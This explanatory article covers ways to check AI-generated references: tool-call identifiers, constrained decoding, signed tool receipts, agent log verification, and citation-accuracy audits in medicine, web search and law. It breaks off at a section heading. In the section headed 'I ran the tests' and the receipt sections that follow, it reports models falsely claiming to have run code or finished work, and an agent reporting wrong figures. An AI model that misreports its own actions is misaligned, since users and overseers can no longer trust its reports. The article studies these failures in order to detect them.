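Hashes work poorly on live web pages because a new advertisement or a visitor counter changes the hash even when the article is the same. *Archiving Software Surrogates on the Web for Future Reference* (2017) used hashes to compare archived versions of web pages about research software, and almost all the pages had changed. It is more useful to search a live page for the cited passage and keep the hash for testing whether the saved copy is intact.

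A snapshot does not prove that the cited page existed, either. If a site returns code 200 for every address, the archive can save the site's error page under an invented address. If the site later goes offline, Rao and colleagues' method would classify the invented link as stale. Somebody has to open the snapshot and read it to rule this out.

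## When can the check be exact?

The check can be exact when software issues its own identifiers, because it then has a complete list of them, like the shop's customers table. The software can look up any identifier that a model refers to and determine whether it exists. This works for order numbers, tool calls, passages of a supplied document and log entries, but not for web pages, which have no complete list. Even with a complete list, a model can still pick the wrong order.

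### A tool call, message by message

A language model only produces text. To look up the weather or issue a refund, it writes a request known as a *tool call*, and the developer's own program, the *application*, carries it out. OpenAI's *Function calling* and Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describe essentially the same sequence. In Anthropic's example, Claude needs the weather in San Francisco:

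1. The application sends Claude the user's question and a list of available tools. One of them is get_weather, which takes a location.
2. Claude's reply contains a tool call with the tool's name, the input ("San Francisco, CA") and an identifier, a long string that begins with toolu_01.
3. The application runs its own weather code.
4. The application sends a second request with the result, "15 degrees", labelled with the same identifier.
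5. Claude reads the result and writes its answer.

OpenAI names the identifier `call_id`. A model can make several calls in one reply, and the identifier matches each result to its call.

In database terms, the call is the parent row, the result is the child row and the identifier is the foreign key. A result whose identifier matches no call in the conversation is an orphan, and the interface rejects the whole request. In *Issue with New Responses API* on OpenAI's developer forum, vijayvinayaraj2000 reported getting the error "No tool call found for function call output".

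The interfaces are stricter than a foreign key because they also reject a call without a result. A foreign key allows the equivalent in a shop's database, where a customer may never have ordered anything. In *Need Help*, Iyer reports the error "No tool output found for function call" after failing to send a result back. LangChain's *INVALID TOOL RESULTS*, from the manual of a library for building such applications, states the rule as exactly one result per call. For tools that operate a computer or a browser, Anthropic adds a second column to the key. The result must repeat the toolset's name as well as the identifier, or the interface rejects it.

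The model rarely causes these errors, because the provider's software usually generates the identifier and the application copies it. In the forum case, the application had sent the result without the original call. LiteLLM is a library that connects applications to different providers. Its manual page *Message Sanitization for Tool Calling for anthropic models* lists interrupted calls, results lost to network problems, edited histories and messages merged from different conversations among the typical causes of orphans.

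LiteLLM can repair such conversations automatically. It deletes any result that has no call, and it inserts a dummy result for any call that has none, with a message that the user skipped or interrupted the tool. If the network lost the real result, the tool may well have run, so this message may be false. A model that reads it could then issue the same refund twice, even though every identifier in the repaired conversation matches.

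Matching identifiers don't prove that the model made the call, either. Another user in the forum thread pointed out that an application can make up its own identifiers, as long as the call and the result carry the same one. When the application resends the whole conversation, it supplies both the register and the reference. The check also doesn't cover the content of the result. If a model asks for the weather in Paris and Bogotá in one reply, and a bug in the application swaps the identifiers on the two results, the interface accepts both and the model reports Bogotá's temperature for Paris.

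### Names and numbers that the model writes

The model does write the rest of the call, which consists of the tool's name and its *arguments*, or inputs. The application can check the name against the list of tools it sent, and OpenAI's sample code raises an error if the name isn't on that list. If an argument is a file name, the application can look for it in the folder, and if it is an order number, in the orders table. These registers are closed, so a failed lookup proves that the model wrote a name or number that doesn't exist.

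The application usually returns the error to the model, which then tries again. According to Anthropic, Claude corrects and retries an invalid call two or three times before it apologises to the user. Retrying works well when the model has left out a city that the user named. With an order number, the second attempt may be another guess, and any guess that matches an existing number will pass the check. A model may also guess when the user gave no number. In 2025, Anthropic's *Choosing a model* warned that its small Haiku models "may infer missing parameters".

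Suppose that Ines Moreau, customer 3, asks the shop's chatbot to refund order 1024, and the model writes 1042. Order 1042 exists, but it belongs to Omar Haddad, customer 2. Whether the software notices depends on what it looks up:

| What the model writes | What the software looks up | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1042 | 1042 | Found, so the shop refunds Omar's order |
| Order 1042 | (3, 1042), with the customer number from Ines's login | Not found, so no refund |
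| Customer 2, order 1042 | (2, 1042) | Found, so the shop refunds Omar's order |
| Order 1031, which Ines also placed | (3, 1031), with the customer number from Ines's login | Found, so the shop refunds the wrong order |

The composite key (customer, order) stops the refund in the second row because the customer number comes from the login and the model supplies only the order number. In the third row the model writes both numbers, so it can write a pair that matches. Even when the customer number comes from the login, the check still passes if the model confuses two of Ines's own orders.

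OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in values the application already has. If Ines has picked the order from a menu, the application has the order number. The developer can then define the tool submit_refund() with no arguments and add the number in ordinary code. The model still decides whether to call the tool, but it no longer writes an order number that could be wrong.

### Pointers into supplied documents

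When an application gives a model documents to work from, it can number the passages and ask the model to cite them by number. If there are 40 passages, the check accepts a citation of passage 17 and rejects one of passage 41.

Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature that does the numbering automatically. Software splits each document into sentences, and Claude attaches pointers to the claims in its answer. The software then turns each pointer into a location and copies out the text there. In one example, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The citation for the colour of the grass covers characters 0 to 20, which are the first sentence and the space after it. The citation for the sky covers characters 20 to 36.

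Since software copies the quotation, the model cannot misquote the document. Willison credits this idea to Matt Yeung, who had earlier called it "deterministic quoting". Anthropic states in a tutorial that the feature will not return citations to documents or locations that the application did not supply. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Citations* documentation called the pointers "guaranteed" to be valid. The current version describes the same mechanism without that promise.

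Claude's citation feature doesn't ensure that every claim has a citation. To extract values from a document, Anthropic recommends having Claude write one line per value. The developer should then check that each line has a value and a citation, because the interface guarantees neither. If the prompt demands only structured data, the answer may contain few citations or none. The application should record a value without a citation as not checked. Claude also reads each document's title but can't cite it, so a claim that comes only from the title has no correct passage to cite.

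A valid pointer can still lead to the wrong sentence. If Claude cited characters 20 to 36 for the colour of the grass, the reader would see an accurate quotation about the sky.

Software can insert individual values as well as quotations. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced SymGen, a method for writing about structured data, such as the statistics of a basketball game. Instead of "Portland", the model writes the name of the field that holds it, visitor.city, inside double braces, and a program replaces the field name with its value. This prevents copying errors. If the model invents a field, the program prints "undefined". In tests on biographies and game summaries, up to 4 percent of outputs contained at least one such failure, depending on the model and the prompt.

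A reference can also point to a field that exists but is the wrong one. If two players each scored 30 points, a reference to the wrong player's score still prints the right number. Three of the researchers checked every reference in summaries of 20 games. They judged that 99.8 percent of GPT-3.5's references and 99.5 percent of GPT-4's pointed to the intended field. They also tried adding references afterwards, by searching the finished text for values that matched a field. This was right only 35 and 46 percent of the time, presumably because many fields in a table of basketball scores hold the same number. Recording where a value came from while the model is writing is much easier than working it out later.

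In a test of SymGen, sixty participants looked for errors in game summaries. They took 20 percent less time when the summaries displayed the source of each number, but they were no better at finding the errors. The model still writes the words around the inserted values, so it can write that a team won with a score that the data gives for the losing side.

### Allowing only valid identifiers

Software can also stop a model from writing an invalid identifier at all. In *constrained decoding*, the program that picks each token first rules out every token that could not lead to a valid string. It then rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens so that they add up to 1:

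P′(t | c) = P(t | c) / Σ P(u | c), summed over all u in V(c)

Here c is the text so far and V(c) is the set of tokens that keep it valid. Tokens outside V(c) get a probability of zero.

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer this for tool calls as *strict mode*. The developer can supply an *enum*, a list of an argument's allowed values. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* lists values outside the enum as a known problem and gives not using strict mode as one likely cause. An April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* promised that inputs in strict mode would always match the developer's specification.

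If the specification describes only a format, the model can still invent a value in that format. One of OpenAI's examples, a pattern for dates and times, lists the twelve months by name but accepts any one or two digits as the day, so it would allow "February 99th 2025 at 10AM". A pattern for four-digit order numbers would allow 9999 even if the shop has no such order. To guarantee that an order exists, the developer has to list the actual orders in the specification.

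Even a complete list has a cost when the right answer isn't on it. Suppose Ines has three orders, 1024, 1031 and 1048, and the software allows only these. She asks for a refund on order 1057, which she placed with a different shop. If each digit is one token, the model might have these probabilities after writing "10":

| Next digit | Before the constraint | After the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0 |
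| 4 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The model was about to write 1057, but the software rules out the 5. The most likely remaining digit is 4, and only 8 can follow it, so the shop refunds order 1048. The finished call doesn't show that the model gave this continuation a probability of only 6 percent.

An ordinary lookup would have rejected 1057, and the chatbot could have asked Ines to check the number. Constrained decoding replaces the reference to a missing order with a reference to the wrong order, and the software can't detect that error.

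The usual remedy is to add an option that means "none of these". OpenAI's strict mode requires the model to fill in every argument, but the developer can allow the empty value null. In OpenAI's example, the type of a temperature unit may be text or null, but the enum lists only celsius and fahrenheit. Under the JSON Schema standard, on which this format is based, a value has to match both the type and the enum, so null is valid only if the enum lists it too. A developer who copies the example should add null to the enum.

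A null option helps only if the model chooses it at the right moment. In Ines's case, the model can write null only at the start, when "1" still looks like the correct first digit of 1057. By the time the constraint rules out the 5, the model has already written "10" and can't go back. It is more likely to choose null if the prompt lists Ines's orders, because the list shows that 1057 is not one of them.

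The developer should also let the model decline to call the tool. Both companies offer a setting that forces a call. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, as of 2025 this setting prevented Claude from writing any text before the call. Claude therefore could not first explain that none of the orders fitted.

### "I ran the tests"

Models also make claims about their own actions. In April 2025 the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation, it claimed to have used a laptop outside ChatGPT. Later models have made false claims about their work too. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes many self-serving falsehoods from 16 models that each worked as agents for dozens to hundreds of hours. The observers never saw a model write in its reasoning that it intended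 to lie and then do so.

A log lets a developer check a model's claims about its own actions without knowing its intentions. If every tool call goes through the application and the application records them all, the log is a closed register. The developer can then require "I ran the tests" to point to an entry in the log, and if there is no entry, the model did not run the tests. This works only for actions that need a tool, since a model may carefully compare two drafts without leaving an entry.

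*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system built on this idea. When a tool runs, the software creates a receipt with an identifier, the tool's name, the time, hashes of the input and output, the number of results and a few extracted facts. It signs the receipt with a code computed from a secret key. The model never sees the key, so it cannot forge a receipt. The model must label each claim in its answer with the receipt that supports it or mark the claim as an inference. If the model reports five emails and the receipt records three, the software flags the claim.

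Basu tested the system on 1,200 answers with inserted errors and 600 without. It caught 94.2 percent of invented tool calls, 91.3 percent of false claims that a search had found nothing and 87.6 percent of wrong counts. It flagged 4 percent of the correct answers. These figures are only a rough guide. The invented calls had identifiers that did not exist, so a plain lookup should have caught all of them. Each of the six kinds of error had 200 cases, but none of the six detection rates corresponds to a whole number of cases. The six rates average 87 percent, but Basu reports an overall rate of 91 percent.

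In the published formula, the signature does not cover the number of results or the extracted facts, the fields that the software compares with the model's claims. Someone with access to the log could change these fields without invalidating the signature. Anyone with the secret key, such as the company that runs the agent, could also sign a false receipt. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the receiver of an action, such as the payment company for a refund, attest the receipt instead.

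### Matching the claim to the record

A claim can cite a genuine log entry that doesn't support it. Suppose a coding agent reports today that the tests pass and cites yesterday's run, but somebody has since changed the code. The entry exists and its signature is valid, but the run didn't test the current code.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, tested substitutions like this by moving valid evidence between claims, runs and versions of a source. A citation and a separate log caught only 18 percent of cases where the evidence belonged to a different claim. Adding a shared run number raised this to 23 percent. Their own record works like a long composite key, linking the claim's exact position in the answer, the cited passage and its version, and a hash of everything the agent did up to that point. With this record, the check caught 99 percent of the swaps between claims,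 and 1,275 of 1,280 substitutions of all kinds. Hu and colleagues assume that the recording software can be trusted, and they test separately whether the passage supports the claim.

If the tests and the code change happened in the same run, the checker also has to compare their order. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a system for grading agents' work that makes comparisons of this kind. One model investigates what the agent did and proposes claims, each with a location in the log or in the saved files. A separate verifier retrieves the content at that location and rejects the claim if nothing is there or if the content doesn't match the claim. For example, it rejects a claim that a lookup returned $200 if the record shows $250. Software compares exact values, and another model judges claims that need interpretation.

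In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a savings report. The agent replies only that it has finished and updated the report. The log shows that it consulted the right bank account before writing the total, so a check for the lookup alone would pass. But the report lists $1,147 spent at Amazon, while the account data in the log shows $1,832.48.

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 637 pairs of runs, each pair having one clean run and one with an inserted fault. It detected 97 percent of the faults and flagged 2 percent of the clean runs. On another set, with 2,586 requirements judged by people, Sauron scored an F1 of 96 out of 100, while a grader that read only the agent's final response scored 65. Sauron has no separate outcome for requirements it could not check. If it runs out of budget before reaching a decision, it marks the requirement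 as unmet.

A correctly reported result can also be false, because the tool may have returned bad data. Among the answers that Basu's system rated "Fully Verified", 1.3 percent of claims were wrong, mostly for this reason. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) gives the example of a tool that returns a corrupted stock quote. The call took place, and an agent that repeats the quote exactly would pass a comparison with the log. The paper's system instead tests the result against rules for what the tool should return. When a result breaks a rule, the system keeps the original data and attaches a warning for the agent to read.

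## How often does an existing source fail to support the claim?

In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) audited nearly 5,000 citations and found one that pointed to an unrelated article. A model was asked about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines, and its answer stated that "vaccine efficacy remained ~91% against symptomatic COVID-19" and cited PMID 34407296. A PMID is the number that identifies an article in PubMed, and this one belongs to an ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine. The efficacy figure was roughly right and the answer named the correct trial, but the PMID was wrong.

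An existence check passes this citation, and without a title beside the number an identity check has nothing to compare.

This is a *wrong-paper citation*, one whose identifier leads to a real work that doesn't support the claim. A model may use the right article but give another article's identifier, which seems to have happened here. Or it may cite the right article but misreport the findings, in which case the title and identifier would match. Jeong's audit counts both kinds of error.

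### Two tests of 4,863 citations

Jeong collected 12,553 unresolved biomedical questions and gave models ten tools for searching sources such as PubMed and ClinicalTrials.gov. The citation audit covers three open-weight models: GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4.

The audit first tested whether each identifier exists. Jeong's first count of invented identifiers was more than ten times too high because it treated requests that had been refused as missing records. A "not checked" outcome prevents this mistake. After repeating the failed lookups, Jeong found that about 35 of the 4,863 identifiers (0.7 percent) were invented.

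A model then read the title and abstract of each real record and judged whether it supported the claim fully, partly or not at all. GLM-5.1 was the main judge, so it also judged its own citations. Claude Opus 4.7, from a different developer, repeated the exercise. In percent:

| Model | Real citations judged | Identifier exists | Full support (GLM) | Partial support (GLM) | Wrong paper (GLM) | Wrong paper (Opus) |
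|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 84.7 | 4.1 | 39.2 | 56.7 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 99.6 | 29.8 | 49.9 | 20.2 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 99.8 | 41.2 | 45.8 | 13.1 | 7.6 |
| All three | 4,649 | 99.3 | 37.4 | 46.7 | 15.9 | 10.6 |

Jeong gives GLM-5.1's existence rate as 84.7 percent in the text but calls it near-perfect in a table caption. Only the lower figure fits the total of 35 invented identifiers. Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 account for about 12 of them (0.4 percent of roughly 1,200 and 0.2 percent of roughly 3,300), which leaves about 23 for GLM-5.1. The confidence interval for the 84.7 percent figure implies a sample of about 155 citations, and 15.3 percent of 155 is about 24.

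GLM-5.1 did worst on both tests, though on a small sample. The other two models almost never invented an identifier, but by the main judge's count, one in five of Qwen3.6's real citations and one in eight of DeepSeek-V4's led to the wrong paper. DeepSeek-V4 supplied 72 percent of the judged citations, so the overall rate mostly reflects that model. Weighting the three models equally would raise the overall rate from 15.9 to 30 percent.

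The gap between 15.9 and 10.6 percent comes from borderline cases. A reader without medical expertise checked 50 citations, chosen to include many that the judges had rejected or disagreed about, and marked six as wrong-paper. GLM-5.1 had marked 18 of the same 50, and Opus had marked 11. Both judges had marked five of the reader's six, including the ophthalmology study. Where a judge marked a citation and the reader did not, the judge may have been too strict, or the reader may have mistaken a shared topic for support. Jeong leaves the question open until medical experts have reviewed the sample.

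The wrong-paper rate also leaves out the many citations that partly support their claims. Only 37 percent of real citations fully supported their claims by GLM-5.1's verdicts, and about 61 percent did by Opus's. When Jeong re-examined 25 partial verdicts under a stricter standard, 10 became "no". If the same proportion held for all of Opus's partial verdicts, the wrong-paper rate based on its verdicts would double to about 22 percent.

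A wrong-paper citation is hard to spot from the rest of the answer. Among 879 answers, those with a wrong-paper citation were about as likely as the others to meet the benchmark's requirement to cite real evidence. Most of those that met it also had a citation that supported its claim. A reader who checked that citation would probably trust the others too. Jeong suggests that this may make a working but wrong identifier more dangerous than an invented one, but did not test how readers react.

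The worst result came from reference answers that a language model had written for the benchmark. Nearly all of their PMIDs existed and would have passed an existence check, but in a sample of about 360 citations, 74 percent led to the wrong paper. Jeong therefore graded the models against checklists instead of these answers.

### How often people misrepresent their sources

Medical authors cited sources that didn't support their claims long before they had language models. Researchers call this a *quotation error*, even when the author paraphrases. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (2025), Baethge and Jergas combined 46 studies that compared about 32,000 statements in medical articles with their cited sources, and estimated an error rate of 16.9 percent. About half of the errors (8.0 percent of all statements) were major, which roughly means the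 source did not support the statement. They found no significant improvement in recent years.

The major errors are the closest match to wrong-paper citations. Their rate is 8 percent for people and 11 to 16 percent for Jeong's three models, so the models are only somewhat worse. The gap is wider when errors of any size are counted. Including partial support raises the models' rate to 39 percent under Opus and 63 percent under GLM-5.1, compared with 16.9 percent for people.

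Neither comparison is exact. People checked the journal articles, while language models judged the citations that models produced, and in the sample of 50 the human reader was far more lenient than either judge. The judges also saw only abstracts, which leave out many details that a full article would confirm. This limitation probably inflates the partial category more than the wrong-paper category, since a second check of 149 citations against full texts still put 16.1 percent in the wrong-paper category.

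The two groups differ more in how their errors are distributed. A person who misreports a paper has usually seen it or another article that cites it. A model can attach a vaccine trial's result to an eye study because their identifiers are only a few digits apart.

### Working links, missing facts

Web links show the same pattern as PMIDs. In Onweller and colleagues' test, where nearly all of the leading models' links worked, a model judge also decided for every cited sentence whether the linked page was on the same topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. These are the results for eight of the 14 models, in percent:

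| Model | Link works | Same topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| OSS-120B | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

GPT-5.4's links were the most reliable in the table, but the pages supported fewer than half of the sentences that cited them. A reader who clicked one would nearly always find a page about the right subject, and would notice that the fact was missing only by looking for it.

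Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times two of the models could use their search tools:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: link works | GPT-5.4: facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6: link works | Claude Opus 4.6: facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0 | 78.6 | 100.0 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 45.9 | 92.3 | 74.4 |
| 50 | 98.6 | 38.0 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| 100 | 97.7 | 37.2 | 100.0 | 58.7 |
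| 150 | 99.2 | 16.7 | 100.0 | 57.9 |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, while the links kept working. Onweller and colleagues at PwC attribute the fall to information overload, in which a model with many pages in its input mixes up which fact came from which page.

Part of the fall could come from how their program pairs sentences with links. If a link comes at the end of a passage, the program attaches it to every earlier sentence in the passage that has no link. If a paragraph has four sentences and one link at the end, and the linked page supports only the last sentence, the program records one supported citation and three failures, even if the link was only a citation for the last sentence. Reports based on more searches may well contain longer passages of this kind.

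The results for two tool calls may also be based on very few citations. Onweller and colleagues give no counts for these runs, but 78.6 percent could be 11 out of 14, and 80.0 percent could be 4 out of 5.

The scoring is strict as well. The judge had to fail a sentence if the page contradicted it, the fact was absent, or the judge was uncertain. For the topic test, the judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page, about 800 words. Onweller and colleagues don't specify whether the same cut applied to the test of facts. If it did, any fact past that point counted as missing. They calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts but do not report how often they agreed with it.

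### Why DeepResearch Bench gives higher figures

*DeepResearch Bench*, a set of 100 research tasks that Du and colleagues published in 2025, reports much better results, with citation accuracies of 78 to 94 percent for leading systems. Accuracy here is also the share of cited statements that the linked page supports. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from this benchmark, so the subject matter probably explains little of the difference.

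The unit of measurement probably matters more. In *DeepResearch Bench*, a language model extracts each statement and its link from the finished report. It might extract only the last sentence of the four-sentence paragraph, which would make the citation accuracy 100 percent instead of 25.

The systems and the judges differ too. The 78 to 94 percent range is for systems from the first half of 2025. Onweller and colleagues tested later models that made many more searches, with the leading ones making 73 to 211 tool calls. With only two tool calls, their two models scored 79 and 80 percent, near the bottom of the *DeepResearch Bench* range. We can't tell how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the scoring without applying both scoring methods to the same reports.

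The two figures also measure different things. The higher one is the one to use for judging whether a link supports the sentence it follows. The lower one is closer to the chance that a reader can confirm any given sentence in a passage by following the next link.

### Invented and misused cases in court

Lawyers must show that earlier decisions support their arguments, so a real case cited for the wrong point can mislead a judge as much as an invented one. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, collects court decisions about filings that contained AI-generated errors and classifies the errors in each filing. Its entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, lists ten invented cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. An existence check would have found only the invented cases, which were ten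 of the 18 errors.

The database grew from 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026 to 2,184 on 10 October, of which 1,492 came from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. Most of the listed decisions involve people representing themselves, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. These totals count decisions, and one decision can involve several kinds of error. Up to mid-December 2025, invented citations were the most common kind, and misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent, according to Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026).

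This ranking probably understates the misuse of real cases. An opponent can detect an invented case by searching for it, but has to read a real one to see that it doesn't support the argument. Also, the database includes only errors that a court noticed and discussed.

Some of Charlotin's entries record only misused real material, with no invented cases. Two of them cover decisions dated 13 November 2025. In *Matter of Matos*, a New York court publicly censured a lawyer over three misrepresented cases, and *LaRoche v. Sterett* in Vermont concerned a single false quotation. If the entries are complete, software that only checked that the cited cases exist would have passed both filings.

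*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a story by the news agency AFP, describes a case in which such errors remained after an attempted correction. A law clerk had found fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it. Seven quotations in the filed brief either did not appear in the rulings cited for them or misrepresented those rulings. The judge fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course, but granted part of the motion.

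Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, combined their own search with Charlotin's data, found over 1,000 filings with fabricated citations and sorted the errors into five kinds. Each needs a different check:

| Error | Example | Check that can find it |
|---|---|---|
| The citation leads to no case | *Graham v. Nyquist* (1974) | Existence |
| The name and the citation belong to different cases | A number cited as *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | Identity |
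| The page is wrong | A brief cites page 511 for a passage on page 514 | Support, at the cited page |
| The quotation is false | A filing quotes words that are not in *Chambers v. NASCO* | A search of the decision's text |
| The case does not support the point | A brief cites *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about defamatory statements that is not in the decision | Support, for the whole decision |

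The page example is one that Liu and colleagues created for testing, and the others come from real filings.

They also had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft legal documents and looked up more than 8,000 citations. Invented or mismatched cases fell from about 25 percent with GPT-3.5 to 1.2 percent with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6 percent with GPT-5.1. These rates cover only the first two rows of the table. For some evidence on the last row, they verified 300 summaries of real cases, which older models had written from the citation alone, and only 42 were correct. They chose the 300 for a benchmark, so this is not an error rate for filings, but it shows that a model may reproduce a case's citation and still describe the case incorrectly.

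Legal briefs, like medical journal articles, contained some of these errors before people used language models to write them. Liu and colleagues' checking program found several citation errors in older briefs to state supreme courts. Liu and colleagues don't report a rate, so there is no legal figure to compare with the 16.9 percent from medicine.

An invented case can enter the legal databases used to check citations. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached a copy of a fake decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, initially imported its full text and linked the citations in it, then removed the text within a few days. Both have also occasionally linked an invented case to a real one with the same citation.

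### Existence, relevance and date

Statutes raise a further problem, because a legislature can repeal an article that a model remembers. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, therefore splits the quality of a legal citation into three tests, each scored 0 or 1. Existence (E) is whether the cited article appears in a register built from Ukrainian court decisions. Relevance (R) is whether courts have cited it in decisions on similar questions, and temporal validity (T) is whether it was in force on the relevant date. The score for one citation is

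quality = E × ½(R + T)

An invented article always scores 0. An article that exists and is in force but has nothing to do with the question scores ½, which seems too high. Even a score of 1 would not show that the article supports the claim, because a model could cite the correct article on customs offences, one that courts often cite, and still state the wrong penalty.

Ovcharov checked only whether the cited sources exist, and the result depended almost entirely on the register. Four models, among them Claude Haiku 4.5 and Amazon Nova Pro, answered 100 questions about Ukrainian law. Between 15 and 21 percent of their citations seemed to be invented when checked against an early version of the register, which had about 467,000 citation records. For the same answers, the share fell to between 0.1 and 1.1 percent when checked against a version built ten weeks later, which had 331 million records.

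A simple model explains most of the change. If an article occurs in k records and the register contains a random fraction p of all records, the chance that the register includes the article is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In the early register, p was about 1 in 700. An article with 1,000 records had a 76 percent chance of appearing in it, and one with 100 records had a 13 percent chance. So models lost points mostly for citing less common law. The register lacked all six consecutive Customs Code articles on customs offences, and an answer that cited only those six scored zero.

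Ovcharov looked up 54 articles that the early register had flagged in a fifth system's answers, and all 54 were real. The later register rejected only four of the articles cited. Two were invented, including Article 393 of a Housing Code that ends at Article 193. One was a real article that no collected decision cites. The fourth, Article 261 of the Labour Code, is within the code's range but missing from every edition in a separate register of legislation. It may have been repealed, in which case the model's error was citing outdated law.

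*NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark on Thai law, avoids much of this trouble by checking citations against the text of the statutes and leaving out those that can't be confirmed or ruled out that way. It also finds that the best models almost never cite a section that doesn't exist, even from memory, although GLM 5.3 Flash did so in 14.9 percent of its citations.

With a good register, checking that sources exist no longer distinguishes the better models from one another. In Ovcharov's data, no two of the four models differed by a statistically reliable amount. Ovcharov concludes that useful comparisons will have to be based on relevance and temporal validity, which the paper defines but does not measure.

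The same paper contains an error that an existence check would not catch. Ovcharov writes that Magesh and colleagues found "fabricated citations in 17–33% of responses" from legal research tools. Their study, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), exists and contains those numbers, but they counted a response as a hallucination if it was incorrect or *misgrounded*, meaning that it misinterpreted a cited source or cited one that did not apply. Because the 17–33% includes false statements about real cases, it is not a rate of fabricated citations.

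## How well can support be checked automatically?

A program can determine exactly whether a quotation appears in the cited source. But most claims are paraphrases, and deciding whether a source supports a paraphrase takes judgement. Researchers now usually use a second language model for this. Such models nearly always detect when a source is about a different subject, but they often accept a source that is on the right subject but doesn't contain the claimed fact.

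### What counts as support

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a test that much later work uses. A claim s is *attributable* to a source P if an ordinary reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s". In their example, an encyclopedia paragraph says that George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and that his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, was released in November 1968. The paragraph doesn't mention his age, but a reader can work out that he was 25 when the album came out, so that claim is attributable to the paragraph.

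The test only works on a claim that makes sense by itself. If a chatbot writes "he was 25 years old", the checker must first work out from the conversation who "he" is and which year the sentence refers to. Whether a source supports a claim can also depend on what the reader already knows. A source that lists the running times of three films supports a total of 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy only if the reader knows that these films make up the trilogy. Two careful readers can therefore disagree about support. The test also doesn't check whether the source is reliable or correct.

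### Citation precision and citation recall

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, turned this test into two measures. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the sentence they belong to. *Citation recall* is the share of sentences that are fully supported by their citations. Suppose a chatbot writes four sentences and cites three web pages, A, B and C:

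| Sentence | Pages cited | What the pages contain |
|---|---|---|
| George Harrison was the Beatles' lead guitarist. | A | A states this |
| His first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, came out in November 1968. | A, B | A names his first album, and B gives its release date |
| He was 25 at the time. | C | C describes a Beatles tour and has no dates |
| He died in 2001. | None | |

The citations fully support the first two sentences, so recall is 2/4, or 50 percent. Three of the four citations help support their sentence, so precision is 3/4, or 75 percent. A and B both count toward precision, though neither covers the whole second sentence, because Liu, Zhang and Liang count partial support when the cited pages together cover a sentence and no single page does.

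An existence check would pass all four citations, because all three pages exist. It would skip the last sentence, which has no citation to look up, just as a database skips an empty foreign key. That sentence counts as a failure when measuring recall, because under these rules every statement about the world needs a source, even an obvious one. An answer that cited the entire web after every sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

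In early 2023, 34 annotators applied these measures to Bing Chat, Perplexity and two other search services. Average recall was 51.5 percent and average precision 74.5 percent. Later benchmarks kept the measures but replaced most of the annotators with software.

### Searching for a quotation

If an answer quotes its source, a program can search the source for the quoted words. This is close to a foreign-key check, with the source's text as the register. If the program has the complete text, a failed search proves that the source does not contain those exact words.

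But legitimate quotations often differ slightly from the original. One court opinion quotes an earlier ruling as "[I]t is the duty of the courts", with brackets to show that the writer changed a lowercase letter to a capital. An exact search for that string in the earlier ruling would fail. The program has to allow for brackets, ellipses and words split across lines, and each allowance makes it a little easier for a wrong quotation to pass.

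A successful search shows only that the words appear in the source. If a medical paper says "We found no evidence that the drug reduces mortality", somebody could quote it as finding that "the drug reduces mortality", and the search would succeed. The words may also belong to someone the author disagrees with. Judges often repeat a losing argument before rejecting it, and a published decision may include a dissent, the opinion of a judge who was outvoted. A search of the decision would match a sentence from the dissent even though the court did not adopt it.

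### Classifiers that test for entailment

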